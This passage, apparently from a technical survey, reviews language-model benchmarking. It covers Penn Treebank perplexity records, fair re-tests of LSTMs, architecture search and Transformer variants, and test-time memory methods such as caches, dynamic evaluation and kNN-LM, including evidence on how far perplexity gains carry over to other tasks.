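| With full-sized embeddings | 65.6 | 70.7 |
| Without averaged SGD | 63.7 | 69.7 |
| Without dropout of whole words | 62.7 | 68.1 |
| Without weight decay (a pull of all weights towards zero) | 61.0 | 68.7 |
| Without activation penalties | 60.3 | 70.1 |
| With fixed sequence lengths | 58.9 | 66.2 |
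| Without a final round of fine-tuning | 58.8 | 66.0 |

Weight-dropping mattered most on both corpora, followed by the small embeddings. Using full-sized embeddings raised the parameter count from 24 to 43 million and worsened the score, which Merity and colleagues attribute to memorisation, though they say stronger regularisation might have reduced the damage. Averaged SGD was third on PTB, while on WikiText-2 the activation penalties mattered slightly more. On PTB, removing any one of the top four would have left the model with a worse score than Zoph and Le's 62.4. The differences cannot simply be added up, since each row removes only one part.

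LSTMs had thus scored from 114.5 to 57.3 on the same text, depending on their size and training, a much wider range than the gaps between the LSTM and the newer designs. Melis, Dyer and Blunsom tuned an almost standard LSTM with an automatic search in the same year and got 58.3. Merity and colleagues lowered their score to 52.8 by adding a cache of recent words, which needs no further training.

### What a small corpus rewards

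All the successful regularisers reduce memorisation, the main problem when a network with 24 million parameters has fewer than a million words to learn from. The problem shrinks with more text. When Zaremba and colleagues trained a translation model on more than 300 million words in each language, the best dropout rate was 20 percent, compared with 50 and 65 percent on PTB.

Inan and colleagues tested the effect of corpus size directly by training a 200-unit LSTM on each half of WikiText-2 and on the whole corpus. The model reached a perplexity of about 148 with either half and 105.9 with the whole. That is a difference of 0.33 nats in loss, slightly more than the 0.31 nats between the PTB perplexities of 78.4 in 2014 and 57.3 in 2017. Their extra loss term lowered perplexity by about 5.5 points on half the corpus and 2.1 on all of it, as one would expect of a method that makes up for missing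 data. A PTB record is therefore good evidence that a method helps when text is scarce, but weaker evidence that it helps when text is plentiful.

PTB also barely tests some abilities that matter elsewhere, such as predicting rare words. A 10,000-word vocabulary like PTB's would exclude the rarest two thirds of the WikiText-2 vocabulary. In 2016, Merity and colleagues introduced a network that could copy any of the preceding hundred words, and its advantage over an LSTM grew as the words got rarer.

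Few of these papers tested whether a model with lower perplexity was also more useful, and those that did used translation or image captions. The usual measure was BLEU, which scores the overlap between a machine's sentence and human versions on a scale up to 100. Zaremba and colleagues found that dropout lowered perplexity on English-to-French translation from 5.8 to 5.0 and raised BLEU from 25.9 to 29.0. For captions, dropout lowered perplexity from 8.47 to 7.99 and raised BLEU from 23.5 to 24.3. Averaging ten networks without dropout lowered perplexity further, to 7.5, but BLEU was only 24.4.

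Zoph and Le replaced the LSTM in Google's translation system with their new cell, with no other tuning, and gained 0.5 BLEU. Press and Wolf found that sharing the decoder's embeddings cut parameters by 28 percent and left translation quality about the same. The methods that set records on PTB carried over to other tasks, but often with smaller gains. The PTB models themselves were not much use for generating text. For example, the large LSTM of Zaremba and colleagues continued "the meaning of life is" with "that only if an end would be of the whole supplier".

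### Penn Treebank in 2025 and 2026

Researchers still train on PTB, mostly because it is small and familiar. Even in 2014 the largest of these LSTMs took only a day to train on a single graphics processor. PTB's most common recent use is to test optimisers, the procedures that adjust a network's weights during training. *Dynamic Momentum Recalibration in Online Gradient Learning* (2026) compares optimisers on LSTMs with one, two and three layers. *From Imperfect Information to Controlled Steps* (2026) compares them on a two-layer LSTM with 200 units per layer, the same size as the unregularised network of 2014. *Low-Order Explicit Hessian Imitation Method for Large-Scale Supervised Machine Learning* (2026) trains a small Transformer, GPT-2 Small, from scratch. In such experiments only the optimiser changes, so a fair comparison matters more than a record low perplexity.

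Researchers also test newer architectures on PTB. *Compact Recurrent Transformer with Persistent Memory* (2025) reports a perplexity of 58.3 for a three-layer Transformer with an added recurrent memory and 56.4 for an ordinary 16-layer Transformer. The AWD-LSTM of 2017 scored between the two.

WikiText-103 and enwik8 offer more text than the Penn Treebank for testing new designs. *Causal Latent Workspaces for Looped Transformers* (2026) tests small Transformer variants on both and trains each model three times from different random starting points. The proposed design had the lowest average perplexity on WikiText-103. On enwik8, a rival beat the smaller version of the proposed design by 0.05, but the proposed design's runs had a standard deviation of 0.20, so the order could easily be due to chance.

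The treebank's grammatical annotations, which language modellers ignore, are also still in use. *Why are language models less surprised than humans?* (2026) compares its models' parses with the treebank's to test how well the models recover sentence structure.

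## The 2017 re-test in which tuned LSTMs beat newer designs

Most groups competing on the Penn Treebank (PTB) tuned their own model and copied their rivals' scores from earlier papers. Melis, Dyer and Blunsom (2017), in *On the State of the Art of Evaluation in Neural Language Models*, instead retrained three of the competing designs and tuned each in the same way. They compared the LSTM, the recurrent highway network (RHN) and the cell found by Zoph and Le's automatic search, which they labelled NAS, for neural architecture search. The LSTM had trailed the other two in published results, but after equal tuning it had the lowest perplexity on both PTB and WikiText-2.

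### Equal sizes and one tuner

Melis and colleagues gave every word-level network either 10 or 24 million parameters in total, whatever its design. They meant to match Zaremba and colleagues' medium and large LSTMs, but those had 20 and 66 million, so the new networks were much smaller.

The tuner could vary how many of the allowed parameters went to the embeddings. With 1,500 outputs in the last layer, the PTB embedding takes 15 million parameters, well over half of the larger limit. An extra layer that reduces the 1,500 outputs to 300 adds less than half a million parameters and shrinks the embedding to 3 million, which leaves far more for the recurrent cells. For some of the shallower networks, this layer lowered perplexity by 2 to 5 points on PTB and by 10 to 18 on WikiText-2, where the vocabulary is larger.

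The designs also had the same optimiser, batch size, sequence length and shared embeddings, and almost the same kinds of dropout. The tuner chose the six remaining settings: the learning rate, the weight decay, the share of parameters in the input embedding, and three dropout rates. LSTMs with several layers had a seventh, for dropout between the layers.

The tuner was Google Vizier, a general-purpose program for this kind of search. It trains a network with some combination of settings and records the validation perplexity. From all the results so far, it estimates how well untried combinations would do and how uncertain each estimate is, then tries those with the largest expected improvement on the best score. Tuning a four-layer LSTM with 24 million parameters took about 1,500 trials.

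Melis and colleagues compared their tuner with a grid search, which tries every combination of a few fixed values. They calculated that testing five values for each of six settings would take 6^5, or nearly 8,000, trials. The correct figure is 5^6, or 15,625, so the tuner saved about twice as much work as they thought.

### The results

This table gives each design's best test score at the larger size, next to the score from the earlier papers. The first three columns are in perplexity and the last is in bits per character.

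| Design | Earlier PTB score | PTB | WikiText-2 | enwik8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 69.0 | 58.3 | 65.9 | 1.30 |
| NAS | 62.4 | 59.7 | 69.8 | 1.33 |
| RHN | 65.4 | 62.2 | 75.6 | 1.30 |

All three designs improved on PTB, the LSTM by 10.7 points, NAS by 2.7 and the RHN by 3.2. A one-layer LSTM with 10 million parameters scored 59.6, level with NAS with 24 million and better than the RHN.

On enwik8, the LSTM and the RHN tied at both 27 million and 46 million parameters. At 27 million, both scored 1.31 bits per character, while NAS scored 1.40. Melis and colleagues attribute the close result to the size of the corpus, since regularisation matters least on a large one. They trained for only 14 passes over the text, about a tenth as many as Zilly and colleagues had used, and did not beat the RHN's published record of 1.27.

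The settings did not carry over well from one corpus to another. The 24-million-parameter LSTM had a perplexity of 76.3 on WikiText-2 with the settings that worked best on PTB, and 65.9 with settings tuned on WikiText-2. The difference is 0.15 nats, slightly more than the 0.14 between the tuned LSTM and the tuned RHN. According to Melis and colleagues, earlier WikiText-2 results came from settings chosen on PTB, so those papers may have understated how well their models could do.

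### How large a gap has to be

Two training runs with identical settings do not give identical scores. The random seed, the number that starts a program's random choices, determines the initial weights. Even with the same seed, scores differ because graphics processors add numbers in a varying order, which changes the rounding.

Melis and colleagues retrained their best networks from scratch to measure this. Rounding alone caused almost as much variation as rounding and a new seed together, which came to about 0.4 points of perplexity on PTB and 0.5 on WikiText-2. They estimated that the limited size of the validation and test texts added 0.12 on PTB and 0.3 on WikiText-2. The scores the tuner selected were about one standard deviation better than the average rerun, so tuning had slightly favoured lucky runs. They concluded that a gap of 1.0 is reliable for networks trained in this way on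 these corpora.

By that standard, the LSTM's leads of 1.4 and 3.9 points on PTB are real differences between the trained networks, and so were many of the gains reported in earlier papers. Zoph and Le, for example, reported an advantage of almost 3.6 points for their cell. Random variation cannot explain a gap of that size, but unequal tuning can, since tuning alone had changed the LSTM's perplexity by more than 10 points.

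Other published gains were too small to pass. Inan and colleagues' extra loss term had lowered perplexity from 69.0 to 68.5. In *Fraternal Dropout*, Żołna, Arpit and colleagues (2017) reported a record 56.8 on PTB, half a point below the AWD-LSTM they had started from. They also trained that baseline ten times with different seeds, leaving out the final round of fine-tuning. Its perplexity averaged 58.32, and the best run scored 58.05. Their own method scored 58.0 in this comparison, about 0.3 below the average run and almost the same as the best one.

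### Whether the set-up favoured the LSTM

Melis and colleagues could not rule out that something in their set-up favoured the LSTM. They thought it more likely that Zilly and colleagues had already tuned the RHN heavily while developing it, as designers of a new model almost inevitably do, leaving less room for improvement. The same reasoning applies to NAS, which Zoph and Le had already tuned with a grid search.

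Some details of the experiment helped the LSTM. Melis and colleagues tested it with one, two and four layers on the word-level corpora, but tested NAS only with one and the RHN only with five. With one layer each, the LSTM and NAS effectively tied on PTB, at 59.5 and 59.7, but the LSTM led by 3.9 points on WikiText-2. This suggests the NAS cell may have been fitted to PTB, the corpus Zoph and Le's program used to select it, although Melis and colleagues wanted results from deeper NAS networks before drawing that conclusion.

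Unlike a textbook LSTM, the tuned LSTM had an input gate that could not exceed one minus its forget gate, which keeps the memory between −1 and 1. With ordinary gates, the four-layer LSTM scored 61.3 on PTB, worse than NAS at 59.7, but a one-layer LSTM with only 10 million parameters scored 58.9. A different form of dropout on the word-to-word connections would have improved the RHN from 62.2 to 61.0 and worsened the four-layer LSTM from 58.3 to 62.9. The four-layer LSTM would then have come last of the three on PTB, as it had in the published records. A one-layer LSTM with 10 million parameters still scored 60.6 with that dropout, about level with the larger RHN. The LSTM's lead on PTB therefore depended partly on choices like these.

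Melis and colleagues took the results as support for Collins and colleagues' earlier finding that different recurrent cells have similar capacity, and that the apparent differences come from how easily they train and how well researchers regularise them.

### Ease of tuning as a merit

Despite that finding, there is still a good argument for new designs, because few people can train 1,500 networks to find the best settings for one. If a new cell reaches a good score after ten attempts and an LSTM needs a thousand, the new cell is the better choice for most users, even if the LSTM eventually scores better. A published comparison that tunes the new design moderately may be closer to their situation than the 2017 re-test.

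*Show Your Work* (Dodge et al., 2019) proposed a way of reporting results so that readers can see this. A paper would give the expected best score after one trial, after two, and so on, instead of a single best score. In one of its examples, a model called LR has higher expected accuracy than a convolutional neural network for up to 10 trials, and lower expected accuracy for larger budgets.

*Showing Your Work Doesn't Always Work* (2020) derives that, if settings are random and independent, the chance that the best of n trials scores no better than v is the chance that one trial scores no better than v, raised to the power n. Suppose 1 in 20 settings gives design A a good score, and 1 in 1,000 gives design B an even better one. Ten random trials have a 40 percent chance of finding a good setting for A and a 1 percent chance for B. With 1,500 trials, the chance for B is 78 percent.

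Melis and colleagues' data give little evidence about which design is easiest to tune, because they did not publish a comparison of how sensitive each design was to its settings. For the four-layer LSTM, they narrowed each setting to between 15 and 25 percent of its full range around the best value, and most combinations in that region came within 3 points of the best perplexity. Results got worse quickly outside it. Three points was about the size of the gap between successive PTB records, so an approximately tuned LSTM could still have lost to a new design. The paper recommended that researchers disclose when a model works only in a narrow range of settings, and suggested "leagues" with fixed computing budgets for each model.

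### Random search against architecture search

Zoph and Le's search had used about 10,000 processor-days. Later methods needed far less computation because candidate cells shared one set of weights instead of each being trained from scratch. Among these methods, ENAS used reinforcement learning, and DARTS turned the choice between operations into a continuous quantity that ordinary training can adjust. Li and Talwalkar (2019), in *Random Search and Reproducibility for Neural Architecture Search*, asked how much such methods gain over choosing cells at random. Earlier papers had answered this with weak baselines, one trying a single random cell and another only eight.

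Li and Talwalkar used the same set of possible cells as DARTS and two forms of random search. In the early-stopping version, they began training more than 300 random cells, let the best quarter continue for four times as long, and repeated this until the remaining cells had gone through the text 300 times. The other version shared weights among cells. For each batch of text, they drew a random cell and updated only the weights it used. They then scored 2,000 random cells with the shared weights and trained the best one from scratch. They did this four times with different seeds and kept the best result.

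| Method, all with 23 or 24 million parameters | PTB test perplexity |
|---|---|
| AWD-LSTM, as published in 2017 | 57.3 |
| AWD-LSTM, tuned automatically | 56.3 |
| ENAS, as published | 56.3 |
| ENAS cell, trained with the DARTS code | 58.6 |
| DARTS, as published | 55.7 |
| DARTS, independent run | 55.9 |
| Random search with early stopping | 56.4 |
| Random search with shared weights | 55.5 |
| Same, with other random seeds | 56.5 |

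A random search has the best score in the table, but it leads DARTS by 0.2 points, and repeating the whole procedure with new seeds changed the result by 1.0, so the lead does not show that random search is better. On this benchmark, a sophisticated search had no measurable advantage over a simple one, and automatic tuning brought an ordinary LSTM to the same level. Li and Talwalkar trained their final cells with the settings that the DARTS group had tuned for its own cells, which probably put the random cells at a disadvantage.

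Short training runs also gave misleading rankings. After 300 passes over the text, the early-stopping cell had a slightly lower validation perplexity than the DARTS cell (63.9 vs. 64.0), but after 3,600 passes its perplexity was higher (58.6 vs. 58.2). Any search that rejects candidates after brief training can misrank them in the same way.

### Transformer modifications in one codebase

By 2021 the same question had arisen for the Transformer. Researchers had proposed dozens of changes to it, but the most widely used models had adopted few of them. In *Do Transformer Modifications Transfer Across Implementations and Applications?*, Narang, Chung and colleagues (2021) re-implemented more than 40 variants in one codebase at Google.

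Narang and colleagues used a baseline model with 223 million parameters and two halves, one that reads a text and one that writes. The model learned to fill in short spans removed from web pages, so their perplexity measures how well a model predicts missing spans rather than the next word. They trained each variant on about 34 billion tokens, then trained it further on language understanding, summarisation and question answering. They separately trained each variant from scratch on translation. Where possible, they kept either the parameter count or the amount of computation about the same across variants.

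Unlike Melis and colleagues, Narang and colleagues did no tuning and gave every variant the baseline's hyperparameters, except for two that they trained with a different optimiser. Most changes did not help. Among the small changes, the clearest successes were gated activations, in which one part of a layer's output multiplies another. One of these, SwiGLU, lowered the final loss from 1.838 to 1.789, which cut perplexity by about 5 percent, and raised the average score on the understanding tasks from 71.7 to 76.0. Across five shorter runs of the baseline, the loss had a standard deviation of 0.005, about a tenth of SwiGLU's improvement in loss.

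The other changes that helped mostly added parameters or computation, or came from people who had developed them in the same codebase. The last group suggests that implementation details matter a great deal. Errors in the re-implementations are a less likely cause, because Narang and colleagues wrote to the inventors of 12 techniques, and the six who replied confirmed that the code was correct.

Narang and colleagues defended their fixed settings by arguing that a useful change should work without special tuning. To check how much they might be missing, they tried 25 more configurations of the Universal Transformer, which applies one block of layers repeatedly instead of stacking different ones. Only two improved on the original configuration. The best lowered the loss from 2.40 to 2.265, still worse than the ordinary Transformer's 2.182 at the same point in training. This test doesn't show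 how much tuning would help the other variants, and the fixed settings favour the baseline because its developers chose them for it.

Perplexity predicted performance on the later tasks fairly well, but better for some tasks than others. The rank correlation, where 1 means both measures put the variants in the same order, was 0.87 for language understanding, 0.80 for summarisation and 0.69 for answering questions from memory. Variants with almost the same loss could still score very differently. Two with final losses of 1.874 and 1.875 scored 54.3 and 70.3 on language understanding. The first changed how the decoder draws on the encoder's layers, and the second changed the normalisation.

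### Audits from 2025 and 2026

In *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them*, Wen, Hall and colleagues (2025) re-tested optimisers much as Melis and colleagues had re-tested recurrent cells. Inventors of new optimisers had claimed to reach a given loss with 1.4 to 2 times less training than AdamW, the standard choice. Wen and colleagues found that tuning only AdamW's learning rate, in a recipe that many of those papers had copied, could make it up to twice as fast on a model with 100 million parameters.

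They then tuned AdamW and ten rivals separately, changing one setting at a time until nothing improved. The best rivals were at most 1.4 times faster than the tuned AdamW. At 1.2 billion parameters they were about 1.1 times faster, though with settings extrapolated from smaller models. Like Li and Talwalkar, they saw rankings change during training, so a comparison partway through could pick the wrong winner.

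In *Most Transformer Modifications Still Do Not Transfer at 1–3B*, Zhao, Lu and colleagues (2026) repeated the 2021 study with newer proposals and larger models. They tested 19 changes to a Transformer with 1.2 billion parameters (their count of 20 includes the unmodified baseline). They trained every model on the same text with the same settings, and matched the amount of computation to within about 0.1 percent. Their main measure was average accuracy on 12 tasks, which had a standard deviation of 0.2 percentage points across three runs of the baseline.

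Six changes were more than two standard deviations better than the baseline, six were more than two worse, and seven were in between. With 19 tests, there is about a 62 percent chance that at least one useless change will pass a 5 percent significance test. After a correction for this, two improvements remained, with gains of 0.9 and 0.7 points. The second, HybridNorm, failed to train at 3 billion parameters in all three attempts, though Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that retuning might have fixed this. Seven other promising changes also beat the baseline at the larger size, but their ranking changed. The baseline was run only once at that size, so an unusually poor result could have made all seven look better than they were.

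Zhao and colleagues also found that loss could badly understate a failure. Their final validation losses correspond to these perplexities:

| Model | Validation perplexity | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 12.0 | 48.3% |
| Sigmoid Attention | 12.8 | 32.2% |
| SSMax | 13.0 | 42.1% |
| AttnRes | 16.7 | 42.2% |

Sigmoid Attention and SSMax both change the formula that decides how much attention each earlier token gets, and AttnRes changes how the layers' outputs combine. Zhao and colleagues describe the first two as within 2 to 3 percent of the baseline's loss, which means their perplexities are 6 and 8 percent higher. Two baseline runs on different hardware differed by 0.015 nats, while Sigmoid Attention was 0.058 nats worse than the baseline. Perplexity therefore ranked all three below the baseline, but it did not predict that Sigmoid Attention would do much worse than the other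 two on the tasks and fail almost completely on one that requires supplying the last word of a passage.

A careful test that finds no difference may also be too weak to detect one. Allen-Zhu (2025), in *Physics of Language Models: Part 4.1*, trained models with 1.3 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens, a common scale for academic studies. Random variation between runs could change benchmark accuracy by 2 to 4 percent, which hid most differences between carefully tuned architectures. The hidden differences included the effect of Canon layers, Allen-Zhu's own addition, which mix each token's representation with those of the three tokens before it.

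Allen-Zhu (2025), in *Physics of Language Models: Part 4.2*, repeated the comparison with between 1.3 and 8 billion parameters and 1 or 2 trillion tokens, using the two best learning rates for each Transformer. In all four combinations of size and training length, the worst run with Canon layers had a higher average accuracy than the best run without them. Perplexity on Wikipedia text was 3 to 4 percent lower with Canon layers. The training text was both better and longer than before, so it is unclear which change made the difference visible. The models with Canon layers also used a modified position encoding. Allen-Zhu invented the layers being tested, but the baseline was not weak. At 8 billion parameters, it beat Nvidia's own model, trained on the same data for the same length of time, by 2.5 points.

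Each run at that size cost about $100,000, so Allen-Zhu varied the learning rate instead of repeating runs with new seeds. At that price, the 1,500 trials that Melis and colleagues used to tune one LSTM would cost $150 million.

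## Lower perplexity from memory added at test time

Three methods lower a trained model's perplexity at test time. The neural cache is a memory that starts empty and fills with words from the test text as the model reads. Merity and colleagues used one to reduce the AWD-LSTM's perplexity from 57.3 to 52.8 on the Penn Treebank (PTB). Dynamic evaluation keeps adjusting the model's weights as it reads, and kNN-LM (k-nearest-neighbour language model) looks up similar passages in a large store of text. All three have produced record scores, but there is much less evidence that they make a model better at anything else.

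### The neural cache

A word that has occurred once in a document is likely to occur again. Grave, Joulin and Usunier (2016), in *Improving Neural Language Models with a Continuous Cache*, give the example of "tiger", which makes up 2.8 percent of the words in Wikipedia's article on tigers but 0.0037 percent of Wikipedia as a whole. Speech researchers had been mixing the frequencies of recent words into n-gram models since the late 1980s, and in 1991 Jelinek's group reported that this lowered both perplexity and word error rate.

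The neural version also considers the context in which each word occurred. The cache stores each word of the test text together with the recurrent network's state from just before it, which is a list of numbers. To predict the next word, the method compares the current state h with every stored state hᵢ:

P_cache(w) = (sum of e^(θ × h·hᵢ) over stored entries for the word w) ÷ (the same sum over all entries)

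The inner product h·hᵢ is large when the two states are similar, and θ sets how much similarity counts. If θ is 0, the formula gives the word's share of the cache. The final prediction mixes the two sources:

P(w) = (1 − λ) × P_model(w) + λ × P_cache(w)

Merity and colleagues used a cache of 2,000 words and a λ of 0.1 on PTB. If the network gives "tiger" a probability of 0.001 and the cache gives it 0.05, the mixture gives it 0.0059, which cuts the loss on that word from 6.9 to 5.1 nats. A word not in the cache keeps 90 percent of its probability, which adds 0.1 nats to its loss.

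On WikiText-2, the cache's largest total gains came from predicting the marker for unknown words and names such as "Meridian" and "Churchill", while its predictions of punctuation and common words such as "of" and "the" were slightly worse. Grave and colleagues found that the cache's benefit depends on repetition when they tested it on LAMBADA, a set of passages from novels in which the model must predict the last word. In the main set, where 83 percent of the passages already contain that word, the cache cut perplexity from 4,088 to 138. In a control set, where only 14 percent do, it raised perplexity from 94 to 129.

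### Dynamic evaluation

Mikolov's group proposed dynamic evaluation for neural language models in 2010. Krause, Kahembwe and colleagues (2017), in *Dynamic Evaluation of Neural Sequence Models*, developed it further. They cut the test text into segments of five words. The model predicts a segment, they record the loss, and then they take one training step on that segment before moving to the next:

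New weights = old weights − η × gradient of the loss + d × (trained weights − old weights)

Here η is the learning rate. The last term pulls the weights back towards their values at the end of training, so the influence of older text fades. Krause and colleagues also scaled each weight's step by the typical size of its gradients during training.

A cache can only favour words it has stored, whereas dynamic evaluation changes the weights and so can also favour similar words or a style of writing. It also works on single characters, which carry little meaning. On enwik8, dynamic evaluation lowered the loss of an LSTM variant from 1.24 to 1.08 bits per character. Krause and colleagues then gave this model, trained mostly on English, 10,000 characters of Spanish and had it continue the text. With fixed weights it soon switched to English, but with dynamic evaluation it kept producing Spanish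 words, along with made-up words that looked Spanish.

### kNN-LM

Grave, Cisse and Joulin (2017), in *Unbounded cache model for online language modeling with open vocabulary*, extended the cache to millions of entries with fast approximate search. Khandelwal, Levy and colleagues (2019), in *Generalization through Memorization*, applied a similar search to the training text instead of the test text. They ran a trained Transformer over WikiText-103 once and stored each of its 103 million words with the network's internal representation of the text before it. At each step of the test, the method finds the 1,024 stored representations closest to the current one. It weights each by e^(−squared distance), adds up the weights for each word and divides by the total weight. The result replaces P_cache in the mixing formula, with λ = 0.25.

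One test sentence, about people gathering on Anzac Day to honour the dead of Gallipoli, has a near-copy in the training articles. The Transformer gave "honour" a probability of 0.025, the nearest neighbours gave it 0.995, and the mixture of the two gave it 0.27.

The method helped even though the Transformer had already trained on every stored word. Khandelwal and colleagues argue that a network is better at recognising that two contexts are alike than at remembering what followed them. Xu, Alon and Neubig (2023), in *Why do Nearest Neighbor Language Models Work?*, traced part of the gain to a more mundane cause. The datastore uses representations from a different point in the network than the ordinary output does, and averaging two different predictions usually helps. When they replaced the datastore with a second, small output layer trained on those representations, they kept about 55 percent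 of the improvement.

The datastore can also hold text the model never trained on. A Transformer trained on 100 million words of Wikipedia had a perplexity of 19.59 on held-out articles, which fell to 13.73 with a datastore of 3 billion words. The same network trained on all 3 billion words scored 15.17.

### The size of the gains

| Corpus | Model | Method | Perplexity before | Perplexity after | Reduction |
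|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PTB | LSTM of Grave and colleagues | Cache | 82.3 | 72.1 | 12% |
| PTB | AWD-LSTM | Cache | 57.3 | 52.8 | 8% |
| PTB | AWD-LSTM, retrained | Dynamic evaluation | 57.7 | 51.1 | 11% |
| WikiText-2 | LSTM of Grave and colleagues | Cache | 99.3 | 68.9 | 31% |
| WikiText-2 | AWD-LSTM | Cache | 65.8 | 52.0 | 21% |
| WikiText-2 | AWD-LSTM, retrained | Dynamic evaluation | 66.1 | 44.3 | 33% |
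| WikiText-103 | LSTM of Grave and colleagues | Cache | 48.7 | 40.8 | 16% |
| WikiText-103 | Transformer | Cache | 18.65 | 18.27 | 2% |
| WikiText-103 | Transformer-XL | Dynamic evaluation | 18.1 | 16.4 | 9% |
| WikiText-103 | Transformer | kNN-LM | 18.65 | 16.12 | 14% |
| WikiText-103 | Transformer | kNN-LM and cache | 18.65 | 15.79 | 15% |

*Dynamic Evaluation of Transformer Language Models* (Krause, Kahembwe and colleagues, 2019) uses the Transformer-XL, which carries stored states over from one stretch of text to the next. Stronger models gain less from memory added at test time. The cache does very little for a Transformer, probably because attention can already copy recent words.

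### Valid scores that belong in a separate ranking

A perplexity is valid if the probabilities at each step add up to one and depend only on text the model has already predicted. All three methods satisfy both conditions. A word enters the cache or changes the weights only after the model has been scored on it, and a mixture of two sets of probabilities still adds up to one. Arithmetic coding would still work, since the receiver could decode each word and then make the same update as the sender. With kNN-LM the receiver would also need the datastore, which was about 300 gigabytes in Xu and colleagues' experiments.

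An adapted score cannot fairly be ranked against one from a model with fixed weights and no added memory. An ordinary LSTM trained by Krause and colleagues scored 103.4 on WikiText-2, far behind the AWD-LSTM's 66.1. With dynamic evaluation it scored 59.8, so a table that mixed the two kinds of score would put the weaker network ahead. No standard discount can correct for this, because the gain varies so much with the model and the corpus. WikiText-2, for example, keeps its articles whole and in order, so remembering recent text helps more there. The fair comparison is between two models with the same method, or between one model with and without it, which is why Merity and colleagues listed the AWD-LSTM twice.

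Researchers have not always agreed on which uses of test text to allow. Khandelwal and colleagues left the Transformer-XL's perplexity of 16.4 out of their comparison because it used dynamic evaluation, which they counted as training on the test set. But their own record of 15.79 relied on a cache of earlier test text.

### Generating text

In *kNN-LM Does Not Improve Open-ended Text Generation*, Wang, Song and colleagues (2023) tested whether kNN-LM also generates better text. Adding the datastore to GPT-2 Small, a 117-million-parameter Transformer fine-tuned on WikiText-103, lowered its perplexity from 14.8 to 12.6. They then gave the model the first 100 tokens of each of 5,000 Wikipedia passages and had it generate the next 150, with and without the datastore.

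The continuations were no better. MAUVE, a score for how closely generated text resembles human text overall, rose from 0.773 to 0.793 with one way of sampling words and fell from 0.807 to 0.793 with another. The overlap between names in the generated text and names in the real article fell from 0.14 to 0.13, so there was no sign of better factual recall. Three English teachers and editors each compared 45 pairs and preferred the plain model 51 percent of the time. With so few judgements, the margin of error is at least 8 points, so the comparison could have missed a modest preference either way.

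Wang and colleagues' first explanation is that the datastore improved the prediction of only 42 percent of the tokens and made the other 58 percent worse. Perplexity can still fall because the mixing formula limits the damage to any one token. With a λ of 0.25, a token keeps at least three quarters of its original probability, so its loss can rise by at most 0.29 nats. The loss on "Honour" in the Anzac Day sentence falls by 2.4 nats, enough to offset the largest possible increase on eight other tokens. A writer using the model, however, gets many slightly worse predictions and only an occasional much better one.

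Their second explanation is that a model generating text searches the datastore using its own output instead of the true text. As the generated passages got longer, the neighbours' predictions became uncertain faster than the model's own.

A possible remedy is to rely on the datastore only when it returns a close match. *You can't pick your neighbors, or can you?* (2022) varies λ in this way and lowers perplexity by about another 4 percent. Wang and colleagues suggested trying this for generation, because their own settings had been chosen for low perplexity. They acknowledged testing only small models and Wikipedia text.

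### Answering questions

Geng, Zhao and Rush (2024), in *Great Memory, Shallow Reasoning*, used larger models, with 7 or 8 billion parameters. They built one datastore from Wikipedia, news and reviews and another from mathematics textbooks. Each lowered perplexity on its own kind of text and raised it on the other. For Llama-2, the first datastore lowered perplexity on Wikipedia from 10.63 to 9.74 but raised it on textbooks from 7.90 to 8.75.

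They then tested the models on 22 sets of questions. On tasks that mostly require matching patterns, such as deciding whether a review is positive, they report that the datastores helped, though unevenly. With the Wikipedia datastore, Llama-3 gained 7 points on one test of whether one sentence follows from another and lost 9 on a second. On tasks that require reasoning, the plain models usually did better. Llama-2's accuracy on GSM8K, which consists of school mathematics problems, fell from 14.8 to 12.1 percent with the first datastore and to 13.5 percent with the textbooks. Most of the other drops were under 1 point, so the evidence that kNN-LM fails to help with reasoning is stronger than the evidence that it does harm.

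To check whether poor search was to blame, Geng and colleagues put the test questions and their answers into the datastore, so that the right answer was always among the neighbours:

| Questions | Perplexity of the answers, plain model | With answers in datastore | Accuracy, plain model | With answers in datastore |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenbookQA | 255.8 | 9.4 | 55.8% | 95.6% |
| Natural Questions | 112.6 | 8.9 | 23.6% | 46.4% |
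| HotpotQA | 158.3 | 8.2 | 25.1% | 49.9% |

Perplexity fell by more than 90 percent on all three, but the model got about half of the answers wrong on two of them. The mixing formula probably explains this. When λ is 0.1, one of the values Geng and colleagues tried, and the neighbours all point to the right word, that word gets a probability of at least 0.1. This caps perplexity at 10, just above the three scores. But if the model itself gives a wrong word a probability of 0.3, that word keeps 0.27 after mixing and can still come first.

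With an ordinary datastore, the neighbours often favoured a wrong answer. When asked for the largest supermarket chain in the UK, the plain model answered Tesco, but the datastore contained a passage about "supermarket giant Asda" and the combined model answered Asda. When asked to count eleven musical instruments, the combined model answered 10, after finding numbers in textbook passages about scheduling. On two of the question sets, Geng and colleagues found that the correct answers had the highest probability when λ was close to 0.

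Nishida, Morishita and colleagues (2025), in *Long-Tail Crisis in Nearest Neighbor Language Models*, found a reason why the datastore helps so little with facts. Khandelwal and colleagues had suggested, from examples, that it was most useful for rare patterns such as names. But when Nishida and colleagues tested it with GPT-2 XL, the neighbours gave a lower probability than the model did when the token being predicted was rare. Only very common tokens gained, because the search usually failed to find the rare ones. The datastore cut perplexity by 25 percent, from 14.37 to 10.74, on the standard test text, which shares much of its vocabulary with the training text. On a new test set with more rare tokens, it cut perplexity by 9 percent, from 17.30 to 15.68.

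### Dynamic evaluation on current models

*Revisiting Dynamic Evaluation* (Rannen-Triki, Bornschein and colleagues, 2024) describes the updated weights as a second kind of memory that extends the model's context. If that is right, a model that has updated its weights on a long document should be able to answer questions about parts it can no longer see. *Can Language Models Learn While They Think?* (Saka, 2026) tested this on recent open models. Each model could see only the last 2,000 or so tokens, and Saka scored each block of 128 tokens before updating part of the model's weights.

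Dynamic evaluation still lowered the loss of three ordinary Transformers on books by 0.15 to 0.23 nats per token, which reduces perplexity by 14 to 20 percent. For the smallest of them, increasing the context from 2,000 to 32,000 tokens barely changed the loss (3.093 to 3.091), while dynamic evaluation lowered it to 2.922. The loss of two hybrid models, which replace most of their attention layers with layers that carry a fixed-size state, fell by less than 0.02 nats. Saka attributes this to such layers already adapting to the text as they process it, but the hybrids were also released later than the Transformers and may differ in other ways.

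The updated weights did not help the models find information. On RULER, a test of locating items in a long text, Qwen3-4B scored 84 percent with all 4,000 tokens in context and 32 percent with only the last 2,000. After updating its weights on the whole text, it scored 31 percent. The other long-document tests gave similar results. Saka concludes that the updates shift the model towards a document's style and vocabulary, which makes almost every later word a little easier to predict but does not store particular facts.

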